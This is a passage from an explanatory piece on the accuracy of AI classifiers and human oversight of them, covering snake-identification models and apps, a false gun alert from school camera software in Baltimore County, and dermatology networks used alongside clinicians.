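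The researchers also assembled 248 photographs of 27 species, many of them deliberately difficult. Some were blurred, and in others vegetation covered part of the snake. When they counted only suggestions of those 27 species, the program scored 72% and members of online snake-identification groups scored 79%. The people, unlike the program, knew where each picture came from. But they could also suggest any of the world's snakes, and only 53% of all their suggestions were right.

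When the program confused two species in the difficult set, it favoured the one with more training photographs in 78% of pairs, compared with 55% for people. It labelled a third of the smooth greensnakes as rough greensnakes, which had more than twice as many training photographs, and never made the opposite mistake. People confused the two about equally often in each direction.

Most of these confusions would not matter to a doctor. Across all the tests, including the one with people, 44 pairs of species had a confusion rate above 10%. In 31 of them both snakes were harmless, and in five both were venomous. The same antivenom works for all the dangerous species on the list, so a mix-up between two venomous snakes would not change the treatment. Such a mix-up could change the treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, where different vipers may require different antivenoms.

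In five pairs, however, the program mistook a venomous snake for a harmless one. It labelled 17% of the copperheads in the difficult set as a kind of garter snake and 14% of the cottonmouths as hog-nosed snakes. These are not reliable error rates, because the set had at most ten photographs of each species and each percentage may represent a single picture.

Later research models did better. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (2025) describes a vision transformer that Bolon and colleagues trained on 386,006 photographs of snakes from around the world. The model identified the species correctly 96.0% of the time and the genus 99.0%.

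The apps that someone could download after a snakebite may be much worse. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management of Snakebite Envenoming* (2026) found 13 apps that claimed to identify snakes with AI, one of which advertised accuracy above 100%. The reviewers tested some of them on 24 photographs. AI.Nature returned no result for any. Snake ID identified two snakes correctly, found no snake in five photographs, named the wrong venomous species in seven and wrongly labelled the snake nonvenomous in ten.

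Snake ID is more accurate, with two correct answers to none. But a person facing a venomous snake would be safer with no answer than with a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of being told the snake is harmless.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

People can also fail to stop a machine's mistake after one of them has noticed it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The school's Omnilert software, which searches security camera video for guns, flagged him as possibly armed.

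Several people handled the alert after that:

1. Omnilert's own review team looked at the image, judged that it might show a gun and passed it to the school district.
2. The district's safety department examined the alert, found no gun and cancelled it.
3. The principal, who had not realised that the safety department had cancelled the alert, reported it to the police officer assigned to the school.
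4. That officer called the local precinct for support.

Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him. They found no weapon. The student later said that he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out, and that officers told him it had looked like a gun.

Human review first failed at Omnilert, where reviewers confirmed a false alarm. The safety department then correctly rejected the alert, but the principal still acted on it. Another careful reviewer would not have fixed that second problem. Requiring the safety department to confirm an alert before anyone calls the police might have, although it would also delay the response to a real gun.

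Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent also defended it. This is a case report and gives no error rate, which would require the number of alerts, the share that were false and the number of guns the software missed.

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if guns were rare enough. Suppose that a school's cameras record a million hand-held objects, one of which is a gun. A detector that always flags guns and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other objects would produce about ten false alarms for the one real gun. Schools may accept that ratio because people could die if the detector missed a gun. But a false alarm can also put a student in danger if no one catches it before armed officers confront them.

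### When relying on the machine makes sense

Refusing all machine advice also has drawbacks, especially for people with no expert to ask. In the PanDerm experiment, the least skilled clinicians gained the most. Tschandl and colleagues also asked dermatologists to reconsider patients they had already seen, this time with the network's probabilities. For benign lesions, the doctors changed 7 of 45 decisions from removing the lesion to monitoring it, and they did not make more such changes for malignant ones. The advice could have spared some patients an unnecessary operation.

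People and machines can also do better together when they make different mistakes. In Tschandl and colleagues' data, individual participants were right 64.8% of the time, groups of participants 73.7%, the network 76.9%, and groups combined with the network 81.0%. The dermatology participants' errors evidently differed enough to partly cancel out, unlike those of the crowd workers who approved pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets.

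People can also learn what to look for from a classifier. The network focused unusually heavily on the skin around actinic keratoses, which are lesions caused by sun damage. That skin is a valid cue because it shows the same damage. When the researchers taught 189 medical students to check it, the students' accuracy on actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

The other main benefit is saved labour. Tschandl and colleagues ran the network on pictures that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own skin. It got the specific diagnosis right for only 53.9% of the pictures, but it flagged 95.2% of the patients who had cancer. It also cleared 59.2% of the patients who did not, so a clinic could have seen fewer people without cancer. However, the sample included few cancers and no melanomas, so the test does not show that the network could safely screen for melanoma, the most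 dangerous kind.

A wildlife agency could save labour in the same way. Suppose it has 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show crocodiles and the rest alligators. A classifier labels 9,000 of them "alligator" with high confidence and leaves the other 1,000 for an expert. The expert also checks a random 300 of the 9,000 and finds no crocodiles. Crocodiles then probably make up less than 1% of the 9,000, so the labels would be good enough for a map of where alligators live.

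It would not be good enough for a crocodile count. One per cent of 9,000 is 90 animals, so the classifier could still have missed most of the 100 crocodiles. If the expert checked 3,000 of the 9,000 and again found none, the number missed would probably be below about nine. The expert would have looked at 4,000 photographs in total, still less than half of the collection.
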